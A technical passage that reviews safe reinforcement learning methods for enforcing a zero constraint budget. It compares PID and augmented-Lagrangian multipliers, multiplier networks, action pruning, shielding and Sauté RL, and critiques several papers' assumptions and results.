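This guarantee fails when costs are estimated. Suppose each batch has 100 episodes, $p = 0.01$, and training divides the objective by $1 + \lambda$, as Stooke and colleagues do. In a batch without violations, the multiplier is zero, so the reward has its full weight. In a batch with a violation, the multiplier may be very large, but the division limits the weight on cost to 1. Even if the robot always takes the shortcut, 37% of batches contain no violation. Averaged over all batches, the reward pulls the robot towards the shortcut with at least 36% of its full strength, and the cost pushes back with at most 1%. The robot keeps taking the shortcut however large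 $K_P$ is.

The controller therefore needs memory that lasts from one violation to the next. In their experiments, Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional term with a moving average that keeps 95% of its old value at each update, so the effect of a violation halves about every 14 updates. When violations are too far apart for this average to retain their effect, only the integral term does.

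### Windup and an integral that discounts old costs

*Integral windup* occurs when a long-lasting error builds up a large integral that takes a long time to unwind. In constrained training, that time depends on the budget $d$, because cost can't go below zero and the integral can therefore shrink by at most $d$ per update. Suppose the cost stays at 60 for the first 100 updates. With a budget of 25, the integral reaches 3,500 and needs at least 140 updates of zero cost to unwind. With a budget of 1, it reaches 5,900 and needs at least 5,900 such updates. With a budget of zero, it reaches 6,000 and never unwinds.

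The weighted average in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* addresses windup under tight limits. It replaces the sum with

$$I \leftarrow I + w(\Delta - I),$$

where $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The integral can then never exceed the largest error measured, and old errors fade. At a zero budget this lets violations return, as the earlier calculation showed. With $w = 0.01$, the integral halves in 69 updates, so a multiplier at twice the threshold is back at the threshold after 69 updates without a violation. The violation probability settles at $1/(p(K_P + K_I))$, so the weighted average merely acts as more proportional gain.

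Unlike this formula, the paper's printed algorithm adds $w\max(0, \Delta - I)$, which can't be negative, so its integral never falls. At a zero budget, that version could keep the rule permanently. With exact costs, however, its integral can't exceed $p$, so it would need $K_I$ above $1/p^2$ to pass the threshold.

The experiment used a car that had to reach goals under a limit of 25. Proportional control alone earned little reward, which the paper attributes to a steady error. Ordinary PID control often exceeded the limit and earned erratic reward, while the weighted average met the limit and earned good reward. The results come from one task, and at a limit of 25 the integral could unwind under either method.

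A newer method drops the memory altogether. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recompute the multiplier from scratch for each batch. They combine the average cost $c$ with a second average, $m$, that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return. When the multiplier is between zero and its cap, it satisfies

$$c + m = d + \frac{\lambda}{\beta},$$

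where $\beta$ now sets how strongly the multiplier responds. This allows a penalty to begin while the average cost is still within a positive budget. At a zero budget, we can insert the threshold $\lambda = 1/p$. In the two-route problem, $m$ is then between 0 and $c$, so the violation probability settles between $1/(2p\beta)$ and $1/(p\beta)$. That is at best half of what proportional control leaves at the same gain. Their result on finding the exact optimum assumes $d > 0$. Their tests on HASARD, a benchmark with first-person camera images, used limits of 5 and 50.

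### Fixed, gradient-updated and PID-updated multipliers

PID multipliers are still used for tasks where the designer presumably wants no violations. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) trains its driving agent with one. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) corrects the cost estimate fed to the controller but keeps the same integral term.

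The broadest comparison casts doubt on whether PID control is better in general. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four with a point robot that navigates and four with a walking or hopping robot that must keep to a speed limit. They first trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map the trade-off between reward and cost. Then they compared the best fixed multiplier for each cost limit with the ordinary gradient update and a PID update, using ten seeds and 35 million steps per run. The cost limits were 10 and 25 for the navigation tasks and 25 and 400 for the speed tasks.

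No method was consistently best, and the ranking changed with the limit even within one task. The next table gives the number of tasks on which the average cost at the end of training exceeded the limit.

| Multiplier | Stricter limit | Looser limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed value | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Gradient update | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| PID update | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

PID control did worst at the stricter limits. On the point robot's goal task with a limit of 10, its average cost was 27.5, compared with 9.1 for the gradient update, though PID control also earned more than three times the reward.

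This is weak evidence against damping, because the experiment used almost none. Spoor and colleagues tested one PID setting, with $K_P = K_I = 10^{-4}$ and no derivative term. At an excess cost of 20, the proportional term adds only 0.002 to the multiplier, and the integral term needs 500 of a run's 1,750 updates to add 1. The results may mainly show that a slow integral works poorly under strict limits. The Sauté RL paper, whose own method has no multiplier, also found that PID control did not clearly beat the ordinary update.

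The best learning rate for the policy can also depend on the multiplier. In *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) found that the best rate for a simulated car was 0.0006 with the multiplier fixed at 1 and 0.0003 with it fixed at 5. They therefore reduce the learning rate as the multiplier grows, and their practical version updates the multiplier with PID gains. Under a zero budget, the integral term would keep the learning rate low for the rest of training, even for decisions that carry no risk.

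### Active disturbance rejection

Zhang and colleagues, whose gradually tightened limit was discussed with the shrinking budgets, report large gains over PID control from *active disturbance rejection control* (ADRC). Their controller treats everything that disturbs the cost, including noise and policy changes, as one unknown force. It estimates that force from recent costs and sets the multiplier to cancel it. As in PID control, the resulting multiplier is a weighted sum of the error, its running total and its rate of change, but the error is measured from the tightening limit. Once that limit reaches zero, the running total can no longer fall.

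All their main experiments used a limit of 25. The table gives the percentage of training episodes in which PPO agents exceeded it, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Ordinary update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, button | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| Car, circle | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| Racing car, goal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| Racing car, push | 58% | 71% | 47% |

ADRC had the lowest rate on all four tasks, while PID control beat the ordinary update on only two. PID control was also sensitive to its gains. On the task where a car pushes a box, reducing $K_D$ from 1 to 0.001 raised the rate from 51% to almost 100%.

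The abstract's headline figures are reductions of up to 74% in the violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. By our calculation, all three match the reductions relative to PID control in a single row of a test of different gains on the racing car's goal task. The same row appears in the appendix under a different algorithm and task, so the size of the best case is unclear. On that task, the five-seed averages give a 35% reduction in the violation rate.

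A low violation rate at a cost limit of 25 also does not imply zero violations. When a four-legged robot had to reach goals, ADRC with PPO exceeded the limit in 0.00% of episodes but still averaged a cost of 3.4 per episode.

The paper's convergence theorem covers any real limit $d$, even a negative one that no policy with non-negative costs can reach, because the underlying model lets the multiplier push the cost up as well as down. In training, the multiplier stops at zero, and Zhang and colleagues leave a full analysis of that restriction for other work. A separate result in the appendix guarantees that the modelled cost eventually stays within the limit if the controller aims for $d - \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ larger than the error that remains after long training. With a budget of 0.01, a designer could aim for 0.005, and better damping would make it easier to stay within 0.005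 of that target. A budget of zero would require a negative target, which the policy cannot reach, so any error that remains after damping is a violation.

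## Augmented Lagrangians in theory and in experiments

An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the square of the constraint violation. In the two-route problem with a zero budget and exact costs, this brings the multiplier to the lowest value that works and makes the safe route the only optimal choice at that value. In the problem of the robot's speed past the kitchen door, no multiplier works, so λ still grows without bound. Recent deep-learning versions either use positive budgets or relax a zero budget to 0.1.

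### The two-route problem again

In each round, the agent finds the policy that maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d) - \frac{\rho}{2}\,(J_c(\pi) - d)^2,$$

where ρ sets the weight of the squared penalty. The multiplier then changes by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \rho\,(J_c - d)\bigr).$$

If the cost is more than λ/ρ below the budget, the combined penalty is constant, so reducing the cost further doesn't increase the penalty. This never happens with a zero budget, because the cost can't be negative.

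In the two-route problem with $d = 0$, a robot that takes the shortcut with probability $q$ earns $q$ and breaks the rule with probability $pq$, so it scores

$$q(1 - \lambda p) - \frac{\rho}{2}\,p^2 q^2.$$

If λ starts at 0 and ρ is at least $1/p^2$, the best choice is $q = 1/(\rho p^2)$, which has a cost of $1/(\rho p)$. The update multiplies this cost by ρ, so λ becomes exactly $1/p$, the threshold. The linear term in $q$ then vanishes and only the squared penalty remains, so $q = 0$ is the only best choice. At the same multiplier, the plain Lagrangian is zero for every $q$, so the robot has no reason to prefer either route.

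For $p = 0.01$, reaching the threshold in one update requires $\rho$ to be at least 10,000. With a smaller $\rho$, it takes about $1/(\rho p^2)$ updates, rounded up. The table compares the method with the plain dual update when the agent finds the exact best policy in every round.

| η or ρ | Final λ, plain update | Final λ, augmented | Updates needed, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 120 | 100 | 4 |
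| 15,000 | 150 | 100 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |

The plain update overshoots, and at a zero budget the overshoot is permanent. The augmented method stops at 100 for a reason that Eckstein and Yu (2025), in *Two Innovations in Inexact Augmented Lagrangian Methods for Convex Optimization*, review: each update is a step of the *proximal point algorithm* on the dual problem. In the present notation, the new multiplier minimises

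$$g(\lambda) + \frac{1}{2\rho}(\lambda - \lambda_k)^2,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the old one. At a zero budget $g$ is flat beyond the threshold, so going further would only increase the second term.

The squared term also helps at a positive budget. With $d = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 100$, the robot has one best policy, which takes the shortcut 10% of the time. Under the plain Lagrangian, its exact best response switches between always and never taking it.

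*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for the final policy in finite problems. If the agent solves each round accurately enough, then after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, the final policy is within ε of the best reward and exceeds the budget by at most ε. The theorem doesn't list the existence of a strictly feasible policy among its assumptions. The proof rewrites the problem as a linear program in the occupancy measure, where the objective stays concave after the squared penalty is added.

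Each round is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning because the penalty squares an expectation, so the reward the agent should maximise depends on how often its current policy breaks the rule. Lu and colleagues solve each round by policy gradient, using on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ gradient evaluations in total. This part of the theory requires every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state. For an automaton product, some episodes would then begin with the rule already broken. If every step in the violation state incurred a cost, no policy could meet a zero budget. A cost incurred only on entry avoids this problem, although other starting states, such as the wet slope, could still make a violation unavoidable.

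### Large penalties and noisy costs

Landing on the threshold requires knowing the exact cost. Suppose instead that the agent estimates the cost from 100 episodes, with $p = 0.01$, $\rho = 10{,}000$ and a robot that always takes the shortcut in the first round. By our calculation, the batch contains no violations with probability 37%, and λ stays at 0. It contains one violation with probability 37%, and λ jumps to 100. It contains two or more with probability 26%, and λ jumps to at least 200 and never comes down.

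Noise also distorts the squared penalty. To follow its gradient, the agent multiplies an estimated cost by an estimated cost gradient. If both come from the same $n$ episodes and each episode costs 0 or 1, the simplest estimators on average add a linear penalty with coefficient $\rho/n$. That coefficient is another 100 in this example, equal to the threshold. Estimating the two from separate batches would remove the extra linear penalty but not the large jumps.

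Lu and colleagues warn that too large a penalty makes the optimisation *ill-conditioned*, meaning much more sensitive in some directions than in others. For a shortcut with $p = 0.01$, the squared term has a curvature of $\rho p^2 = 1$ in $q$. For a route that always breaks the rule, the curvature is 10,000, and gradient ascent on $q$ diverges at any step size above 0.0002. A designer who doesn't know the risks can't tell which step size is suitable. The review in *CSPO* adds that one parameter controls both the policy's penalty and the multiplier's step, so in deep reinforcement learning the multiplier can grow too fast and oscillate unless the designer tunes ρ for each task.

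### The speed problem still has no finite multiplier

A robot that passes the kitchen door at speed $x$ earns $x$ and breaks the rule with probability $x^2$. With the squared penalty it maximises

$$x - \lambda x^2 - \frac{\rho}{2}x^4.$$

At $x = 0$ the slope is 1 whatever λ and ρ are, so the robot always moves. Setting the derivative to zero gives $1 = 2x(\lambda + \rho x^2)$. The bracket is the next multiplier, so the best speed is $1/(2\lambda_{k+1})$ and

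$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \frac{\rho}{4\lambda_{k+1}^2}.$$

(This assumes $\rho \ge 1/2$, which keeps the speed below its maximum of 1.) If λ stayed bounded, every update would add at least some fixed amount, which is a contradiction. Treating the updates as small steps gives

$$\lambda_k \approx \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\rho k\right)^{1/3}.$$

With $\rho = 10{,}000$, the multiplier is about 14 after one update, 196 after 1,000 and 1,957 after a million. The probability of a violation falls to about one in 150,000 after 1,000 updates and one in 15 million after a million. Under the plain dual update, the multiplier also grows as the cube root of the number of updates in the long run, with η in place of ρ. So the squared term only removes the robot's indifference at a multiplier that already works.

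Raising ρ during training speeds this up. If ρ doubles every round, we calculate that λ grows by about 26% per round and the violation probability falls by about 37%. *Convergence analysis of primal-dual augmented Lagrangian methods and duality theory* (2024) describes methods of this kind, which converge even with unbounded multipliers because the penalty grows enough to compensate, but its own analysis requires the multipliers to have at least a bounded subsequence. The drawback of a growing penalty is the sensitivity to noise described above.

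### Constraints at every time step

*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems*, presented in 2021 by Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, is an early application to reinforcement learning. It requires the expected cost at every time step to be at most zero. If costs can be negative, this is stricter than a limit of zero on the expected total, because a negative expected cost at one step can't offset a positive one at another. With non-negative costs and a zero budget, the two requirements are equivalent.

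Their sufficient condition for strong duality has two parts. Every policy that meets the limit on the total must also meet it at each step, and the set of feasible policies must have a non-empty *relative interior*, meaning an interior within the smallest flat space that contains the set. To satisfy the first part, they suggest clipping the cost by replacing $g$ with $\max(g, 0)$. The clipped cost is non-negative and its limit is zero, so Slater's condition fails.

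The proof then relies on the duality theorem of Paternain and colleagues, which assumes Slater's condition. A non-empty relative interior is a much weaker assumption, since even a set containing a single policy has one. The endless series of shortcuts is a counterexample. It satisfies both parts of the condition, because its only feasible policy is to stay put and its costs are never negative, but its duality gap is 1, so strong duality fails. The conclusion still holds for finite problems, by linear programming, and the duality gap did go to zero in their test on a grid of 30 cells.

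The penalty that Li and colleagues use also differs from the one above. They square the cost of each step before taking the expectation:

$$r - \lambda \max(g, 0) - \frac{\rho}{2}\max(g, 0)^2.$$

Penalising the squared cost at each step keeps each step's reward fixed within a round, so any standard algorithm can maximise it. But if the cost is 0 or 1, as when an automaton assigns a cost of 1 on entry to the violation state, squaring it changes nothing, and the penalty only raises the weight on the cost from λ to $\lambda + \rho/2$. In the two-route problem, the robot would again be indifferent when this weight equals $1/p$.

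Two of their three experiments used 0/1 costs. On the grid, policies converged faster and with fewer violations at $\rho = 1$ and $\rho = 2$ than without the penalty. Those runs amount to plain Lagrangian training with the multiplier starting at 0.5 or 1 instead of zero. The same applies to the pendulum experiment, where the pendulum had to avoid an obstacle, except that $\rho$ also grew by 15% per round.

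Only the third task tested a truly quadratic penalty. A simulated running robot had to keep its speed below 1, and the cost was the excess speed. Initial penalties of 0.05 to 0.2 reduced violations and sped up convergence. An initial penalty of 2 that grew by half each round made the robot overcautious, which Li and colleagues attribute to poor exploration.

### Augmented proximal policy optimization

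Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), penalize the square of the amount by which the estimated expected cost exceeds the budget, as the classical augmented Lagrangian method does. Their algorithm, APPO, combines this penalty with PPO's limits on how far a batch can move the policy, and increases the penalty coefficient ρ whenever a measure of the violation exceeds $1/\rho$.

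The APPO paper attributes part of the method's stability to a margin that adapts during training. The penalty starts once the cost exceeds $d - \lambda/\rho$. With a limit of 25, a multiplier of 1 and $\rho = 0.1$, it starts at a cost of 15. A zero budget leaves no room for this margin, so the penalty starts only when the expected cost is already positive.

Dai and colleagues also state a theorem that, for some large enough finite ρ, the augmented problem and the constrained problem have the same optimal policies. This can't hold for every problem with a zero budget. In the speed problem, the only safe speed is 0, but the robot moves for every finite λ and ρ.

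The experiments covered eight tasks with limits from 3 to about 103. APPO's average cost met the limit in all eight, and in seven it had the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. On the point robot's goal task, with a limit of 25, APPO earned a reward of 23.6 at a cost of 24.3, compared with rewards of 16.2 for the ordinary dual update and 11.3 for PID control. But the costs varied widely. On the task where a car presses buttons, the average cost was 23.9 with a 95% confidence interval of ±52.3, so the true average could be far above the limit.

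### A multiplier for each state

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALaM, which trains a neural network to give each state its own multiplier, so that the penalty needed in the riskiest state isn't applied everywhere. For the kitchen rule, such a network could assign a high multiplier at the kitchen door while the robot is carrying the chemical and a low one otherwise, provided it received the automaton state as an input.

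The constraint requires the expected discounted cost from each starting state $s$, written $F^\pi(s)$, to be at most zero. Since costs are never negative, no policy can achieve $F^\pi(s) < 0$ at any state, so Slater's condition fails.

Networks of multipliers tend to be unstable. Adjusting the network to raise the price in one state also changes the price in similar states, and training on newly visited states can erase penalties that are still needed elsewhere. ALaM responds with two changes. It adds a squared penalty $\frac{\rho}{2}F^\pi(s)^2$, which acts before the network has caught up. It also computes the multiplier that the classical update would give,

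$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda(s) + \rho F^\pi(s)\bigr),$$

and trains the network to match this target by minimising the squared difference. At a limit of zero the target is never below the current multiplier, so each state has its own ratchet.

The convergence theorem assumes that the network can match its targets exactly, and that reward and $F$ are bounded and continuous in the policy. It also assumes that the reward is concave and $F$ is convex, which is hard to satisfy in navigation. Convexity would require the average of two policies to be at least as safe as the two policies are on average. But if a robot can safely pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the average of those two policies steers straight into it.

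Convexity isn't enough either. The proof takes an arbitrary optimal multiplier and shows that the training sequence never moves away from it, so it works only if one exists. Slater's condition would normally guarantee that, but it always fails here. The speed problem, treated as a single decision with $F = x^2$, satisfies the listed assumptions because its reward is bounded, continuous and concave and its constraint is bounded, continuous and convex, yet its multiplier goes to infinity. This example has no saddle point, although Zhang and colleagues say that the convexity assumption guarantees one.

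### Experiments with a limit of 0.1

For the experiments, Zhang and colleagues loosened the limit from 0 to 0.1 to avoid overly conservative policies. They combined ALaM with the SAC algorithm and trained it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks for 4 million steps with five seeds. The penalty ρ grew by 1% whenever violations were too large, up to a maximum of 5. With ρ at 5, a shortcut with $p = 0.01$ would need 2,000 exact updates to reach its threshold at a limit of zero, but at a limit of 0.1 the robot may take the shortcut every time.

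With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant risk of 0.001 per step gives $F = 0.1$ in every state. This satisfies the looser limit, but a robot with that risk has a 63% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps. The looser limit also lets multipliers fall, by up to 0.5 per update at $\rho = 5$, so the experiments don't test the ratchet.

After normalising reward and cost within each task, Zhang and colleagues found that ALaM balanced the two best overall. The multiplier network with neither the squared penalty nor the regression oscillated strongly. PID control and a method adapted from APPO oscillated less but often earned lower rewards. The most informative comparison kept the squared penalty and replaced only the regression with ordinary gradient ascent on the network. Training became less stable, which suggests that the squared penalty alone doesn't account for ALaM's advantage.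 The normalised scores rank the methods but don't measure the rate of violations.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) reports absolute costs for another method with the same limit of 0.1. The method trains a policy with an augmented Lagrangian and lets a planner replace the policy's action when a learned model predicts at least as much reward and no more cost. After 5 million steps, its average cost per episode was between 0.3 and 5.4 on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. SafeDreamer, an earlier method that also uses an augmented Lagrangian, had a measured cost of zero on four of the seven tasks but earned much less reward on all four. On one of those four, it couldn't begin collecting data because the episodes could end too early. Both methods also plan with learned models, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect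 of the squared penalty itself.

### What an infinite multiplier indicates

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the multiplier network and also uses it to detect states where no safe action remains. If every policy exceeds the limit from some state, each update raises that state's multiplier, and it goes to infinity. Ma, Guan and colleagues take a multiplier of zero to mean that the state is safely inside the limit, a finite positive one to mean that it is on the boundary, and an infinite one to mean that the limit can't be met. In practice, they treated any multiplier above 2 as infinite.

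In one episode, the multiplier rose above 2 when moving blocks came close to the robot, which turned round and waited, and fell again once the blocks had moved away. The limit allowed up to 10% of steps to be unsafe. On the point robot's button task, the new method exceeded this limit in 3 of 100 test episodes, compared with 52 to 73 for three methods that constrain only the average. On the car's goal task, it exceeded the limit in 8 episodes, compared with 47 to 77 for the other three. However, the new method earned the least reward on both tasks.

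At a zero limit, this reading is unreliable. A state where the robot can take either the safe route or a shortcut with $p = 0.01$ needs a multiplier of 100, far above 2, although a safe action is available. In the speed problem, the multiplier goes to infinity even though the robot could stop. Conversely, a state with an unavoidable violation probability of one in a million needs 2 million updates with $\eta = 1$ to reach a multiplier of 2.

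The multiplier's growth rate is a better guide than its size to whether a violation can be avoided. On the wet slope, where the lowest possible cost is 0.02, an augmented Lagrangian with $\rho = 10{,}000$ raises λ by at least 200 per update, so λ is at least 200,000 after 1,000 updates. In the speed problem, λ reaches only 196 after the same number of updates. With exact costs, steady linear growth suggests that a violation is unavoidable, while slowing growth suggests that there is a safe option that the robot approaches but never quite takes.

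*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) applies the same three-way interpretation to highway driving. Its cost comes from a safety index and can fall to −0.1, so multipliers can return to zero in safe states, as with the safety index of Ma, Liu and colleagues.

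## Methods that enforce a zero budget without a multiplier

With non-negative costs, a zero budget amounts to a list of actions that the agent must never take. Given a finite model of the environment, a short calculation finds all of them, and the agent then maximises reward over the actions that remain. This requires neither a multiplier nor Slater's condition, but an unavoidable risk, however small, can rule out every policy. Methods that learn from experience have worked well on simulated robots, though with weaker guarantees.

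### A list of forbidden actions

A positive budget does not forbid any action outright. The robot may take a risky shortcut if it does so rarely enough, so whether one choice is acceptable depends on all its other choices. A zero budget does not allow this trade-off. An action is *unsafe* in a given product state if taking it leaves a positive probability of a violation whatever the robot does afterwards. A policy meets the zero budget exactly when it never takes an unsafe action in any state it can reach. Picking up the chemical is safe because the robot can still take the corridor route.

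*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano et al.) expresses the constraint as a *barrier* that adds 0 to the reward for a safe transition and $-\infty$ for a violation. This is equivalent to using an infinite multiplier from the start. The barrier doesn't depend on the rewards, so the same list of unsafe actions applies to every task in the building.

### Pruning the product model

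For a known finite model, the calculation works backwards from the violation state:

1. Mark every product state whose automaton state is the violation state.
2. In each unmarked state, remove every action that has a positive probability of leading to a marked state.
3. Mark every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.
5. Maximise reward using only the remaining actions.

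A state where the episode ends needs a "stop" action, or step 3 would mark it by mistake. The loop finishes because there are only finitely many actions to remove. Every removed action is unsafe, since it can lead either to a violation or to a state where all actions are unsafe. Every remaining action leads only to unmarked states, each of which has at least one remaining action. A robot that uses only these actions can therefore never reach the violation state.

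In the kitchen example, suppose the corridor connects to the other three rooms, and the kitchen also has doors to the laboratory and the storeroom. Step 1 marks the four product states in which the automaton is in *violated*. Step 2 then has the following effect.

| Product state | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| (laboratory, not carrying) | Nothing | Pick up, enter kitchen, enter corridor |
| (laboratory, carrying) | Enter kitchen | Enter corridor |
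| (corridor, carrying) | Enter kitchen | Enter laboratory, enter storeroom |
| (storeroom, carrying) | Enter kitchen | Enter corridor, stop |

Every state in the table still has an action, so step 3 marks nothing and the loop ends. The robot can still visit the kitchen before the pick-up. Two of the three original options remain: the corridor route, worth 6, and leaving the chemical on the shelf, worth 0. The robot takes the corridor, which is the best policy under a zero budget.

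Pruning removes a shortcut with $p = 0.0001$ as easily as one with $p = 0.5$, whereas the multiplier had to reach 10,000 for the rarer risk. Pruning also solves the problems that had no finite multiplier. Every positive speed past the kitchen door is unsafe, so only $x = 0$ remains. In the endless series of shortcuts, every shortcut is unsafe, so the robot stays put. The duality gap doesn't matter because pruning never uses the dual. But a computer can't check infinitely many actions one by one, so these two cases need an argument like the one above.

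### Why one step of lookahead is not enough

Suppose the robot is in the laboratory with the chemical and can leave by a dry passage or a wet slope. On the slope, every action carries some chance of sliding through the kitchen door. Stepping onto the slope doesn't break the rule, so a filter that checks only the next automaton state would allow it, and one step later would have to block every action.

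Pruning takes two passes here. The first removes all the actions on the slope and marks (slope, carrying). The second removes the step onto the slope from (laboratory, carrying), where the dry passage is still available. If there were no dry passage and the robot couldn't wait in the laboratory, (laboratory, carrying) would also have no actions left, and a third pass would remove the pick-up.

The action blocking that Quint and colleagues used checks only one step ahead. That is enough for a rule such as "never move in the same direction four times in a row", because the agent's own choice determines the automaton's next state and another direction is always available.

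### Shields and the accuracy of the model

Pruning depends only on which transitions are possible, so it treats chance as an opponent who always picks the worst one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) sets up this game on the product of the rule's automaton and a simplified model of the environment. Solving the game gives the *winning region*, the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the opponent does. A *shield* then blocks actions that would take the agent out of this region. In the paper's running example, the agent can win from most of the game's 602 states.

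*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) builds its shields from the *maximally permissive* strategy, which allows every action that stays in the winning region. Such a shield reduces the agent's reward no more than the rule itself does. A shield can also operate from the first training step, so *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) can guarantee safety during and after learning.

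These guarantees depend on the model. Omitting a possible transition from the model can lead to a violation, while including one that never happens can make the robot needlessly cautious. In the 2017 shielding paper, a run counts as a win for the agent if the environment departs from the model, so the guarantee doesn't cover such runs.

The labels that drive the automaton must also be accurate. If a sensor misses one pick-up in 1,000, the automaton stays in *not carrying* after each miss and the shield leaves the kitchen door open. The true violation probability can then be as high as 0.001, although it is zero in the model.

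### One unavoidable risk

The start state must remain after pruning, but a very small chance of failure can cause it to be removed, as in the wet slope example. Suppose that at every step the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of rolling through a kitchen door, whatever it does. Pruning then removes the action of picking up the chemical, and if the robot starts with the chemical in its gripper, no policy remains.

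The designer could leave the fault out of the model and prune the rest. By our calculation, if the omitted transitions have total probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the resulting policy breaks the rule with probability at most $\varepsilon H$ in an episode of $H$ steps. For a delivery of 20 steps, this bound is 0.00002. Leaving out the fault therefore means accepting a small positive budget.

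When the model is known and finite, an explicitly positive budget doesn't require a multiplier either, because the linear program over occupancy measures solves the problem directly.

### Tracking a remaining budget

In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano and colleagues add each run's remaining damage budget to the state. The budget starts at $\Delta$ and falls by 1 each time damage occurs. Their example with one decision state shows why the agent needs this number. Going left earns 1, causes 1 unit of damage and returns the agent to the same state, while going right ends the episode. The best policy goes left exactly $\Delta$ times. A policy that doesn't depend on the remaining budget must always go right, because going left with any fixed positive probability could exceed the limit.

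If we instead treat this example as an ordinary CMDP with an expected budget of 5, the best stationary policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. The damage then averages 5 but, by our calculation, exceeds 5 in about a third of runs.

The minimal budget for an action, which also served to detect infeasible rules, satisfies

$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s'} \Bigl[\mathbf{1}(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a')\Bigr],$$

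where the maximum covers every possible next state and $\mathbf{1}(s,a,s')$ is 1 if damage can occur on the way there and 0 otherwise. Castellano and colleagues start with zeros everywhere and apply the formula repeatedly. The starting point matters, because adding the same constant to every value of a solution gives another solution. A policy is safe exactly when it never takes an action whose $k_*$ exceeds the remaining budget. When that budget is zero, it only matters whether $k_*$ is zero, so the calculation can stop counting at 1 and becomes the pruning algorithm.

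An estimated model is good enough if it contains exactly the right set of possible transitions, even if its probabilities are wrong. If every possible transition has probability at least $\mu$, then

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu}\log\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}$$

samples of each state-action pair give such a model with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 12 product states, four actions and $\mu = \delta = 0.01$, this is about 1,170 samples per pair, or 56,000 in total. As with the authors' method for detecting unsafe actions one by one, the agent must be able to sample any pair on request.

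A per-run budget doesn't help with the faulty robot. If an automaton assigns a cost of 1 only on entry to the violation state, no run's total cost can exceed 1, so $\Delta = 1$ permits everything. Only a budget on the probability of a violation can allow some risk of violation without permitting everything.

### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, adapt the remaining budget to deep reinforcement learning. The policy receives the remaining budget $z$ as an extra input, which starts at $d$ and changes by

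$$z \leftarrow \frac{z - c}{\gamma_c}$$

after each step, where $c$ is the cost of the step and $\gamma_c$ its discount factor. Once $z$ is negative, a fixed penalty $n$ replaces the normal reward. The method changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm alone, so it works with PPO, TRPO, SAC and others.

The next table gives their results from training episodes on Car Goal, a Safety Gym task in which a car must reach a goal near an unsafe area. The last two columns give the 90th and 99th percentiles of episode cost.

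| Method | Reward | Average cost | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without constraints | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID-controlled multiplier | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian, worst 1% of episodes | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Sauté TRPO earned about 5% less reward than unconstrained TRPO and almost eliminated the cost. For the Safety Gym tasks, Sootla and colleagues set the budget to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, which was about 20 here rather than zero. The multiplier methods therefore met their own constraint, which limits only the average cost. A trip through the unsafe area seems to cost around 50, so a limit of 20 on every run probably forces the car to go round it.

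Sauté TRPO also violated its own constraint in some episodes. If 99% of episodes have zero cost and the average cost is 0.22, the remaining episodes must average at least 22, which is over the budget.

The budgets in the other main comparisons were 30, 40 and 10, and one further test used random budgets between 5 and 100. The published code divides each cost by $d$, so it can't run with $d = 0$. For an automaton that assigns a cost of 1 on entry to the violation state, a budget of 0.5 would enforce the same rule as a budget of zero, because a single violation makes $z$ negative. But $z$ would then only duplicate the automaton state, since it would stay at its starting value until the violation and give the robot no earlier warning.

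The finite penalty also brings back the threshold problem. In theory $n$ is infinite, and Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values for finite $n$ approach those of the infinite case as $n$ grows. With $n = 200$, as in their double-pendulum experiments, and a reward discount of 0.99, the penalties after a violation add up to at most 20,000. A shortcut that adds 1 to the return would still increase the expected return if its probability of breaking the rule were below 1 in 20,000. When they raised $n$ to 10,000 and 100,000, more episodes had unusually high costs, which they attribute to numerical problems.

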